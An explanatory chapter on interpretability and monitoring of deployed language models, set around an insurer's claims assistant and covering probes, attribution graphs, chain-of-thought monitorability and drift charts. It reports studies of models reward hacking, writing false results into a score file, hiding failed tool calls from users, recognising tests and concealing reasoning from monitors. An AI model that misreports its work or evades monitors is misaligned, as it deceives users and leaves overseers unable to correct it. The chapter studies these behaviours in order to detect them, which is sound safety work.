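Training a transcoder is expensive, and it may not always be necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced circuits, small sets of components that produce a behaviour, directly on the neurons of the open model Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to choose the right verb form, such as "are" after "The parents". If $m$ is the model's preference for the right form over the wrong one, then

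$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit only}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing})}.$$

"Circuit only" means that the researchers set every other component they were studying to its average value, and "nothing" means that they did this to all of them. If the preference is 4.0 in the full model, 3.8 with the circuit only and 0 with nothing, the faithfulness is 0.95. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula with the circuit disabled and the rest intact, and should be close to zero. If it is high, the model has another route to the same answer, and the circuit is only part of the explanation. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures. The sentences followed four simple templates, so these results are weak evidence of how the model would handle a claim with three clauses and a letter.

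*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) partly supports the use of neurons. It finds that many features in 13 openly available transcoders each closely match a single neuron. In late layers, these features account for more than half of the activity. Transcoders reconstruct activations better and pick out finer concepts, but a pruned set of neurons behaves more like the original model.

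Reading the graphs also takes less work than it used to. *ADAG* (2026) automates every step from tracing a circuit to describing it in words. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model label and group the features. This costs between about 5 and 60 cents a graph, compared with one or two hours of a researcher's time. On 100 questions like the one about Dallas, the language model found the intermediate step 97 times. However, they tested the method on one small model, and on arithmetic the labels were too coarse to capture the structure that earlier research had found. An insurer investigating mistakes about deductibles might well have the same problem.

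In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in ordinary sentences and a second copy to rebuild the activation from that description. The training reward increases as the rebuilt activation gets closer to the original. The rebuilt activations capture 60–80% of the variation in the originals.

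Something like one of their cases could happen with the insurer's payment tool. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied on its own answer. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which showed features for "ends with 91" already active on the original question. A trace of the system would show the mismatch between the tool's result and the reply, but not where the model's number came from.

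The descriptions often contain false statements about the text that the model has read. General themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur at several neighbouring positions are also more reliable. In a test reported in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an automated auditor tried to discover the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. It succeeded 12–15% of the time with these descriptions and less than 3% without them. Describing each activation takes hundreds of tokens, so the method takes too much computation to read long records in full.

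Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes the Jacobian lens, a method that finds, for every word in the vocabulary, the activation pattern that makes the model more likely to use that word later. When Claude is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answers 8. The pattern for "spider" appears partway through the computation, although the word is nowhere in the text. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the pattern for "manipulation" was active while the model wrote false results into a score file.

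These patterns make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. Removing them almost stopped multi-step reasoning from working, but the model still wrote fluently and found facts in a passage about as well as before. The lens is therefore more likely to help if the model compared the two deductibles and chose the wrong one than if it automatically copied the nearest number.

### Probes

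A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations to detect one property. In its usual form it calculates

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

where $h$ is the list of activations at one layer, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. With three activations $h = (2, -1, 0.5)$, weights $w = (1.2, 0.4, -0.6)$ and $b = -1$, the sum is $2.4 - 0.4 - 0.3 - 1 = 0.7$, and $p$ is about 0.67.

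To build a probe for "the model is treating this claim as glass damage", the insurer could collect 500 clear glass claims and 500 clear water claims. It runs the model on each and saves the activations from one layer, at the point just before the model states the deductible. It then fits $w$ and $b$ by minimising

$$L = -\sum_i \left[\, y_i \ln p_i + (1 - y_i) \ln (1 - p_i) \,\right],$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for glass and 0 for water. This penalises confident mistakes most. A simpler method sets $w$ to the average activations on glass claims minus the average on water claims. In either case the language model itself doesn't change.

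The insurer should then test the probe on claims from another year or region. If the glass claims in the training set happened to be shorter, the probe may have learned to detect short forms. Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, the insurer can push the activations along $w$ and see whether the chosen deductible changes more than it does after a push of the same size in a random direction.

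Probes require little computation because the model has already computed the activations. A model with 32 layers of 4,096 activations has around 8 billion weights and needs roughly that many multiplications to read one fragment, while the probe needs 4,096. Running the probe on every fragment of a day's 10,000 claims takes about as many multiplications as the model needs to read ten fragments. An operator can therefore run a probe on all its traffic, often as the first stage of a larger monitoring system. But running a probe requires access to the activations, so an insurer that rents its model has to ask the provider to do it.

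In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026), Goodfire applied probes to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score on a task without doing what its developers wanted. The researchers tested three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common benchmarks for agents and found reward hacking in 50–96% of the runs. Their examples include reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution, so a narrower definition would presumably give lower rates.

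Researchers found the direction $w$ by taking the difference in average activations on simple, artificial examples of code. To check what it represented, they looked for the internet texts that activated it most strongly. One was about manufacturers who design computers to be fast only when someone runs a speed test, and another was about an image-processing system that cheated by hiding information in its output. Neither text resembles the code examples, which suggests that the direction represents something broader than a coding style.

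Goodfire says its probes catch cases missed by a language model reading the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before acting), and that they generalize well beyond their training data. The company sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in this result. The word "know" in the title claims more than a probe can establish, but a signal that reliably accompanies cheating is useful whether or not it reflects knowledge. Anyone who wants to use such a probe should test it on their own traffic, because precision depends partly on how common reward hacking is. Where 96% of runs involve reward hacking, a monitor that flagged every run would have a precision of 96%.

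### Tracing an output to training text

An auditor may also ask where the model learned to do what it did. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, compares responses from the institute's OLMo models with their training data. It finds passages in a response that also occur word for word in the training data, keeps the long and unusual ones, and shows the documents that contain them. The search covers trillions of fragments of text and takes seconds. It is possible because the institute publishes its training data, which most companies don't.

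A match shows that the model could have learned the passage from that document, but not that the document caused the output. A sentence such as "the deductible applies to each claim" may occur in thousands of documents, and removing any one of them from the training data would probably have changed nothing. The model may also have copied the sentence from the clause it has just read. A document can also influence the model without sharing a phrase with the output, and a search for exact matches will miss it.

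The direct test is to retrain the model without the suspected documents and see whether its behaviour changes. This costs far too much for a large model, but it may be affordable if the insurer has only adapted an existing one. Suppose the insurer adapted the model on 5,000 old claims, and in 60 of them staff had applied the glass deductible to water damage. It can remove those 60, repeat the adaptation and run the bathroom claim again. It should also repeat the adaptation with 60 random claims removed, because results vary from one training run to the next.

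Reading a model's activations can help find training examples that may have caused a failure. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw in their descriptions of the activations that the model represented the user as a native speaker of that language long before it switched. They suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they later found such examples. A search for matching Russian phrases might have returned plenty of ordinary Russian text instead.

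### How much to expect from internal readings

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks, a goal it called still "far out of reach". The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features much as transcoders do. It measured progress mainly by how well a small number of features could reconstruct the activations, but later found that it could not say what a better score was good for. The team also predicted that probes built on such features would work better on unfamiliar data, which turned out to be mostly false.

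The DeepMind team still thinks that partial understanding can be valuable. Its main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did not misbehave on Anthropic's existing alignment tests. The model had become better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. When researchers subtracted the direction for this recognition from its activations, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. Nanda (2025), who leads the DeepMind team, points out in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that this simple method worked better than more complex ones. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* therefore advises researchers to choose a task with a measurable result, try the simplest methods first, and develop new ones only when those fail.

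The 2026 results fit this advice more than they contradict it. The Jacobian lens and the natural-language descriptions have helped with real audits, and their developers tested them by changing activations and watching the output. Neither comes close to fully explaining what a model computes. The team doesn't rule out that more ambitious work could eventually succeed.

An insurer rarely needs a full account of what happens inside the model, because it asks narrow questions. To find out why the model ignores the rule on causes, the insurer should start by editing inputs, which works even on a rented model. If it runs the model itself, it can add a probe. An attribution graph is worth the effort only for a costly, recurring mistake that edited inputs can't explain. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced free software for making these graphs on open models.

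The insurer can also test a repair without a complete explanation. If the auditor moves the rule on causes to the top of the input and the model then chooses the right deductible on each of 100 new claims with mixed damage, she can be 95% confident that it gets fewer than 3% of such claims wrong.

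## Reading the model's written reasoning

The auditor found by editing inputs that the glass clause led to the €250 deductible, but she did not learn why the model preferred that clause. She can also ask the model to write out its reasoning in a chain of thought. Suppose the insurer turns this on and runs the bathroom claim again. The model writes that two deductibles could apply, that the lower one is fairer to the customer, and that it will therefore subtract €250. The text works as a plain-language trace of the model pathway. It lists intermediate steps in order, and she can read it in a minute without access to the activations.

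She should still test the explanation by raising the glass deductible in the input to €750, which makes the €500 water deductible the lower of the two. A model that chooses the lower amount would then subtract €500. If it subtracts €750 and gives some other sensible reason, the customer's interest probably didn't determine its original choice.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

A chain of thought is faithful if it reports the real causes of the answer. The remark about fairness does not, but an unfaithful chain of thought can still be useful to a monitor. This one mentions the glass clause, and a program that compared the clause with the cause of damage on the form could stop the payment.

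The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Monitorability depends on the reader as well as the text. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, OpenAI, December 2025) gives the example of a model whose reasoning is faithful but in French, which makes it useless to a monitor that can't understand French.

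In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested faithfulness by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Someone reading the reasoning to find out what influenced these answers would therefore have missed the hint most of the time.

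But copying a professor's answer takes almost no reasoning, so these experiments can't establish what a model would write during a long, difficult task.

### Why hard tasks need written reasoning

About 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere argued in July 2025 that a model has to write down part of its reasoning on hard tasks. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, base this on the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. Each layer of a transformer can use only the results of the layers below it. A model with $L$ layers can therefore perform about $L$ steps in sequence before it writes the next fragment of text. To continue a longer chain of steps, it has to write down an intermediate result and read it back. After $n$ fragments, the longest possible chain has about

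$$D = nL$$

steps. With 32 layers, that is 32 steps for a single fragment and 16,000 for a reasoning text of 500 fragments. The limit applies to steps that depend on each other. A layer can do a great many independent calculations at once.

The written text thus serves as working memory, and people can usually understand it because the model learned to write from human language. Korbak and colleagues call a model's need for this memory "necessity", and its habit of reasoning in writing even when it doesn't need to "propensity". The habit has also been useful for monitoring, since models that cheat on a task have often written phrases such as "Let's hack" first, but further training can change it.

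Korbak and colleagues acknowledge several gaps in the argument. Some harmful actions may be easy enough for a model to take without writing anything. On a hard task, the model may write down only the innocent part of its reasoning and do the rest in its activations. If training rewards only correct answers for long enough, the words in a model's reasoning could lose their ordinary meaning, because nothing in the training keeps the text readable. If a model has information that its reasoning is monitored, it might deliberately hide things. The limit on unwritten steps comes from the transformer architecture, so a different design could remove it.

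The insurer mostly depends on the model's propensity to write out its reasoning, because choosing between two deductibles takes few steps and a model can easily do it without writing. An agent that spent weeks diverting payments while hiding the evidence would probably have to plan, so the argument that it needs to write out its reasoning is much stronger.

### Measuring monitorability

To measure monitorability, researchers need cases in which they already know what the model did. Guan and colleagues get these cases from three kinds of test.

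| Test | How the researchers know what happened | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intervention | They change the input and see whether the behaviour changes | Adding a patient's own diagnosis to a medical case |
| Process | The problem has only a few known solutions | A physics question that requires one of three sets of theorems |
| Outcome-property | The result itself reveals what the model did | An impossible programming task whose tests nevertheless pass, so the model must have cheated |

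A second model, the monitor, then reads what the first one produced and has to detect the influence, the method or the cheating. Its score is

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{recall} \times (1 - \text{false positive rate}).$$

A monitor that flags 90% of real cases and 5% of harmless ones scores $0.90 \times 0.95 = 0.855$. One that flags everything scores zero, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25. Precision would be a poor measure here because, as with the reward-hacking probes, it depends on how often each model misbehaves. A monitor with a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 1% has a precision of 99% if half of the cases are real, but only 50% if 1% are.

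Intervention tests need a correction, because a model may give the hinted answer without needing the hint. Suppose it guesses among four options and so picks the hinted one 25% of the time. With the hint it follows the advice in 80% of runs and guesses in the rest, which brings the hinted answer to 85%. The researchers can observe only these two totals. From them, they know that the hint caused at least

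$$\frac{0.85 - 0.25}{0.85} \approx 71\%$$

of the hinted answers. They give full marks for recall to any monitor that flags at least this share. In this example the true share is 94%, so a monitor could miss a quarter of the influenced answers and still get full marks. The correction matters less when the model rarely gives the hinted answer by itself, so Guan and colleagues recommend open questions over multiple choice.

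In a comparison of monitors that saw different parts of the record, those that saw only the agent's actions (its tool calls, their results and the final answer) did only moderately well. Monitors that saw only the reasoning did much better, and those that saw everything generally did best. Longer reasoning also tended to be easier to monitor. Asking a model follow-up questions and showing the monitor the reasoning behind the model's replies improved the results further.

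The monitor failed most clearly on tasks the agent couldn't complete, for example because every tool call failed. Some agents hid this from the user, and the monitor found no sign of the deception in their reasoning. Such a lie takes no planning, so the insurer should expect the same if its payment tool fails and the assistant tells a customer that the money is on its way. The trace of the tool call would expose the lie even if the model's reasoning didn't.

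The monitor in the main comparisons was GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI model. Guan and colleagues note that this may have favoured OpenAI's other models, which could share its phrasing. They also had to leave out several models from Google and Anthropic because these return only a summary of their reasoning to customers. An insurer that rents such a model can store the summary but cannot check what it omits. OpenAI released most of the test data and the scoring code in April 2026, so other teams can now repeat much of the work (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*).

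### Signs of decline in 2026

In December 2025, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI reported fairly encouraging findings from two large runs of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success. In both runs, monitorability rose at first and then stayed mostly level, with a notable dip midway through one of them. It largely rose and fell with the length of the reasoning. But *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) tested several families of models and found that the early rise isn't automatic and depends strongly on the training data, including its variety.

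OpenAI was more pessimistic eleven months later. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki and colleagues studied two abilities that could make written reasoning less informative: solving problems without writing, and controlling what the reasoning text contains. They found that models solve more without writing when their perplexity is lower. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

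$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$-th fragment that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely fragments. Developers work hard to lower this number because it makes models better at nearly everything, so the loss of monitorability is a side effect of ordinary progress.

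The study also found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* had described weak control as good news. Even then, control wasn't weak in every model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was later found to have very strong control, which nobody had noticed because the benchmark for it didn't exist when the model came out.

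AISI has since measured both abilities in models it tested before release. It asked models to solve mathematics problems without written working, and estimated how long each problem would take a strong competition student. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this without being told. In AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.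 In AISI's simulations, recent models were also more likely than earlier ones to evade monitors that read only their actions.

These findings are compatible with OpenAI's results from 2025. The earlier tests measured what a monitor could learn from the reasoning that models did write, while most of the later ones measure what models can leave out. A model that can do a task without writing out its reasoning may still write it out. But as the limit for tasks done without written reasoning rises from 6 minutes to 40, monitoring depends for more tasks on the model's habit of writing rather than its need to. 凤凰网 also reports that Google DeepMind rates Gemini 4 Argon as less monitorable than its predecessors, and that OpenAI reports a significant drop in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra.

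The decline is therefore well supported, though it is harder to say how much less effective monitors have become in everyday use. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. It sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

### Training pressure, architecture and reasoning effort

Developers can make written reasoning less informative by rewarding or punishing what it contains. If a model loses points for writing that it will cheat, it can stop cheating or stop writing about it, and the second may be easier to learn. Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Cheng quotes, reports on a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the reward took the reasoning text into account. The share of reward hacks in which the model gave no hint of what it was doing rose from 11.2% at the start to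 36.4% by the end, so even a perfect reader of the text would have caught 64% of the hacks, down from 89%. Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the text, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

Guan and colleagues also trained models to hide their reasoning, to check whether their tests could detect it. When they rewarded text that made later actions hard to predict, the reasoning became much shorter and eventually consisted of filler words such as "Weasel", and monitorability fell sharply. When they penalized models for mentioning just three topics, monitorability fell in only one of 13 evaluations, so a developer who ran a handful of tests could easily have missed the drop.

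The pressure can be accidental. OpenAI found that it had mistakenly graded the reasoning text of some of its models, and after investigating, it concluded that this probably hadn't damaged monitorability much. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* broadly agrees, and says the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the mistake would otherwise have caused about deploying those models. The pressure can also be indirect. Korbak and colleagues warn that training final answers to look good can affect the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. They make no recommendation on whether companies should show the reasoning to users, because users could report problems, but the company would then have a motive to train the text to look harmless.

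Not all training on the reasoning has to be harmful. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a further training stage that rewards text for being informative about the model's own output. They use mutual information,

$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C),$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the output $Y$ and $H(Y \mid C)$ is what remains after reading the chain of thought $C$. If the two deductibles are equally likely, the uncertainty is one bit. Text that reveals the choice is worth the full bit, and text that fits either choice is worth nothing. No monitor takes part in this training, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular one. Monitorability improved in all three test models whose reasoning had become less informative, including one that had learned to hide things from a monitor. In models whose reasoning had not been degraded, the training also made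 it easier for monitors to predict unsafe responses.

A model's architecture limits how many reasoning steps it can take without writing them down. Some experimental models reason in their activations and may never need to put that reasoning into words. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that a developer might give up a small capability gain that would make the reasoning much harder to read. That is a lot to ask of a company whose competitors may not do the same. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned of a race into unmonitorability.

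The insurer can't choose how its provider trains or designs a model, but it can often choose the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model writes before it answers. Guan and colleagues found that a smaller model at high effort can match a larger one at low effort and be easier to monitor, though it needs more computation in total. If the insurer raises the average reasoning from 200 to 2,200 fragments a claim, 10,000 claims a day will add 20 million fragments. At €10 per million, a plausible price, this costs €200 a day, or two cents a claim. The longer reasoning also slows each answer and gives the automated reviewers more to read.

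### Tracking how much goes unwritten

If written reasoning is useful partly because models need it, developers should track how much models can do without it. A model's design sets an upper limit on how many steps it can perform in sequence before it writes the next fragment. A looped transformer raises this limit by passing its activations through the same layers several times. With 32 layers and four passes, it can perform 128 steps instead of 32. Developers can calculate this limit before training, when the design is still easy to change.

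The limit alone isn't enough, because a better model achieves more in the same number of steps. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) therefore asks all leading developers to publish how the perplexity of their base models relates to the length of the tasks those models can do without written reasoning. OpenAI has already done so. A developer could use such a curve to predict, before the later stages of training, roughly how much a new model will be able to do unobserved. The post also cites reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. If so, the jump from 6 minutes to 40 may come partly from its design and partly from better prediction, and AISI's figures can't show how much each contributed.

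*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four other figures that outsiders need: how natural the reasoning reads, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect misbehaviour, and how much the reasoning helps them do so. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish some of these, but none publishes all four. Constantin reports that under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers file such reports with the EU's AI Office.

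The insurer can run its own small test whenever the provider changes the model. It picks 200 old claims on which the assistant chose the right deductible in all ten runs, and adds to each a note from the customer's broker stating a different amount. Suppose the assistant follows the note on 60 claims and mentions it in the reasoning on 48 of them, or 80%. After an update, it again follows the note on 60 claims but mentions it on only 30. A drop that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tests. The insurer should then rely less on the reasoning text and more on checks that don't use it, such as comparing the clause version with the one in force.

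## Detecting gradual loss of performance

An assistant that decides 98% of claims correctly can slip to 97% without any single claim looking unusual. For the insurer, that means 100 more wrong decisions a day. To notice the loss, someone has to count mistakes across many claims and compare the count with an earlier one.

### Deciding what to watch

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collected current practice in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The report draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025 with 33 federal staff, 26 outside experts and 157 members of a NIST consortium. Two reviewers sorted the statements from the workshops and papers into six categories of monitoring, which the insurer could apply as follows.

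| Category | NIST's question | What the insurer could measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Share of audited claims with a wrong payment |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service? | Response times, failed tool calls |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people and of high quality? | How often claims handlers overrule it |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Forms with hidden instructions to the model |
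| Compliance | Does it adhere to regulations and directives? | Letters that lack a required notice |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether wrong refusals fall mostly on some groups of customers |

Gradual loss of performance belongs mainly to the first category. In that category, workshop participants worried more about how to measure than about what to measure. They lacked baselines, agreed thresholds for action, reliable ways to detect drift, and correct answers to compare outputs with. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues think this may mean researchers neglect them. One participant warned that users ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Another said it was unclear what to do after finding an anomaly.

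The NIST document records opinions and does not test any method. Field tests of monitoring methods are rare. Naveed and colleagues found 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool. Only nine evaluated it in live production, and 45 offered no formal evaluation, so a buyer of monitoring software has little evidence beyond the vendor's claims.

### Baselines and the four kinds of signal

Suppose the insurer audits 500 randomly chosen claims a day for 20 days and finds 200 mistakes, an average of 10 a day. The auditors have to work out each payment from the form and the policy in force, because the trace contains the outdated clause, and an auditor who relies on it will approve the overpayment.

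This baseline is an estimate based on 200 mistakes, so the true average could plausibly be between 8.6 and 11.4 a day. The 20 days should include weekends and a month end, and exclude any known incident. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) adds that evidence of reliability expires when the model, the documents it draws on or its tools change. After such a change, the insurer should run the old and new versions on the same audited claims before it starts a new baseline. Otherwise, if the new version makes more mistakes, the new baseline will treat the higher error rate as normal.

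A rolling baseline, such as the previous 30 days, carries the same risk. If the average number of mistakes per day starts at 10 and rises by one each month, each month looks much like the one before, but after ten months the average has doubled.

Audited answers are the most direct signal of performance and the most expensive. If each audit takes ten minutes and labour costs €40 an hour, 500 audits a day require about 83 hours of work and cost about €3,300.

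Corrections from users cost almost nothing, but they are one-sided because customers report underpayments and seldom report overpayments. They can also come very late. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) puts the wait for the true outcome at 30 to 180 days in fraud detection and 12 to 36 months in consumer credit.

Statistics on inputs and outputs are available the same day for all 10,000 claims. Input statistics include the mix of claim types and the length of the forms, and output statistics include the approval rate and the average payment. Some outputs reveal an error much sooner than others. If water-damage payments have a standard deviation of €4,000, the average of 200 payments varies by about €280 from day to day, enough to hide an overpayment of €250 for a week or more. The average deductible that the assistant applies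 to those claims would reveal the same error on the first morning, because it would fall from €500 to €250.

### The population stability index

Banks and insurers often measure a change in their inputs with the population stability index,

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i},$$

where $e_i$ is the share of category $i$ in the baseline and $a_i$ is its share now. No term can be negative, because the two factors always have the same sign. Suppose the insurer's claims were 60% motor, 30% home and 10% travel during the baseline period, and are now 45%, 35% and 20%. The index is

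$$(-0.15)\ln 0.75 + 0.05\ln 1.167 + 0.10\ln 2 = 0.043 + 0.008 + 0.069 = 0.12.$$

A common rule of thumb treats an index above 0.2 as drift, and Solozobov uses 0.25 for credit data. The insurer can ignore this change under either rule. But neither rule accounts for sample size. With 10,000 claims a day and three categories, chance alone produces an index of about 0.0002, so the change in the mix is certainly real. With 100 claims spread evenly over ten categories, chance alone produces about 0.1.

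The index does not measure mistakes. If the assistant gets 1% of motor claims wrong, 2% of home claims and 8% of travel claims, the new mix raises its overall error rate from 2.0% to 2.75%. If the three rates are instead 2.6%, 1.0% and 1.4%, the new mix lowers the overall rate from 2.0% to 1.8%. The index is 0.12 in both cases. On the morning when the lookup began to return the outdated clause, the index would have been close to zero because the mix of claims was the same as the day before, even though 200 claims went wrong.

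Tracking the mix of incoming cases can still protect an audit. If auditors keep sampling 60% motor, 30% home and 10% travel claims, they will go on reporting an error rate of 2.0% after a change in the mix of claims has raised the true rate to 2.75%. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil et al., 2024) describes the same problem in a hospital that checks a fixed number of men and women each month while its patient population changes.

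### Why a change in the correct answer is invisible without labels

A label is the correct answer for a case, as established by an audit or a later outcome. Write $x$ for a claim and $y$ for its correct decision. The claims that arrive, together with their correct decisions, follow the distribution

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x).$$

Data drift is a change in $P(x)$, the kinds of claim that come in. Concept drift is a change in $P(y \mid x)$, the correct decision for a given claim. (Some researchers call these virtual and real drift, as *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) explains.)

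A monitor without labels reads only the claims and the outputs the assistant computes from them. The distribution of this data depends on $P(x)$ and the assistant, not on $P(y \mid x)$. If only $P(y \mid x)$ changes, the distribution stays the same, and the monitor raises alarms no more often than it would by chance. A larger sample or a better statistical test does not help.

Suppose the insurer's staff had forgotten to add the new clause to the database in March. Claims, retrieved clauses and payments would look the same as in February, but every water-damage payment would be €250 too high. The real incident was easier to catch because the index rebuild changed the text that reached the model. A monitor that tracked clause versions or average deductibles could have detected it without any labels.

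Solozobov demonstrated the limit on 1.37 million loans from 2008 to 2018. The experiment reversed the recorded outcome, default or no default, for up to 25% of the loans in a year and left the rest of the loan data unchanged. Four monitors, which tracked the model's scores, input features, prediction uncertainty, and prediction confidence, gave exactly the same readings as before in every year. This result was certain in advance because none of the monitors uses the outcomes.

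The untouched data are more informative about everyday use. Solozobov's model was trained on loans from 2008 only, and the index for its input features was above 0.5 in every later year. From 2012 on, all four monitors were always in alarm, so further deterioration could not change the combined warning score.

Solozobov suggests comparing several models, because a new disagreement between them may indicate concept drift. But if all the models are fixed and receive the same claims, their disagreement depends only on the input distribution, $P(x)$. A second model helps detect concept drift only if it has newer information, such as the current policy or recent outcomes. Some methods estimate performance before delayed labels arrive. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), for example, tests a model under the shifts that engineers observe in production and estimates how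 much performance each repair would recover. These estimates help engineers decide what to fix first, but they cannot account for a change that leaves the observed data unchanged.

The practical way to detect gradual loss of performance is to label a subset of the data. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) describes this as a realistic alternative to labelling everything, which few operators could do at production speed.

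### Cumulative sum charts

The number of mistakes in a daily audit varies even when nothing is wrong. With an average of 10, anything from 4 to 16 is ordinary. A rise to an average of 15 is therefore hard to recognise on any one day, but the small excesses add up. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps track of them:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - \mu_0 - k).$$

Here $x_t$ is the number of mistakes on day $t$, $\mu_0$ is the baseline average, and $k$ is an allowance for ordinary variation, usually half the rise the operator wants to detect. The sum $S_t$ starts at zero and can't go below it, so a run of good days can't cancel out later bad ones. The chart raises an alarm when $S_t$ reaches a chosen level.

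The insurer wants to catch a rise from 10 to 15, so it sets $k = 2.5$, and it chooses an alarm level of 16. Each day the chart adds the number of mistakes minus 12.5. A week after the rise might look like this:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistakes found | 14 | 17 | 13 | 16 | 18 | 12 | 17 |
| $S_t$ | 1.5 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 10.0 | 15.5 | 15.0 | 19.5 |

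The alarm comes on day 7, which is typical because the sum grows by 2.5 a day on average and $16 / 2.5 = 6.4$. During that week the error rate across all 10,000 daily claims is 3% instead of 2%, so about 700 extra claims go wrong before anyone is warned.

A lower alarm level shortens the delay but produces more false alarms. These are approximate averages:

| Alarm level | Days to detect a rise from 10 to 15 | Extra wrong claims | False alarms |
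| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 2.4 | 240 | One a month |
| 8 | 4 | 400 | Two a year |
| 16 | 7 | 700 | One in 15 years |

If a wrong claim costs €250, moving from level 16 to level 8 saves about €75,000 each time the error rate really rises, but adds two false alarms a year. If each one takes two people a day to investigate, that is around €1,300, so level 8 looks much better.

A simpler rule would raise an alarm on any day with 20 or more mistakes. It would give about one false alarm a year and take around eight days to detect the rise. A cumulative sum chart with the same false alarm rate would take about five days. The difference is larger for smaller rises, so these charts suit slow decline. According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, researchers have already applied them to clinical AI.

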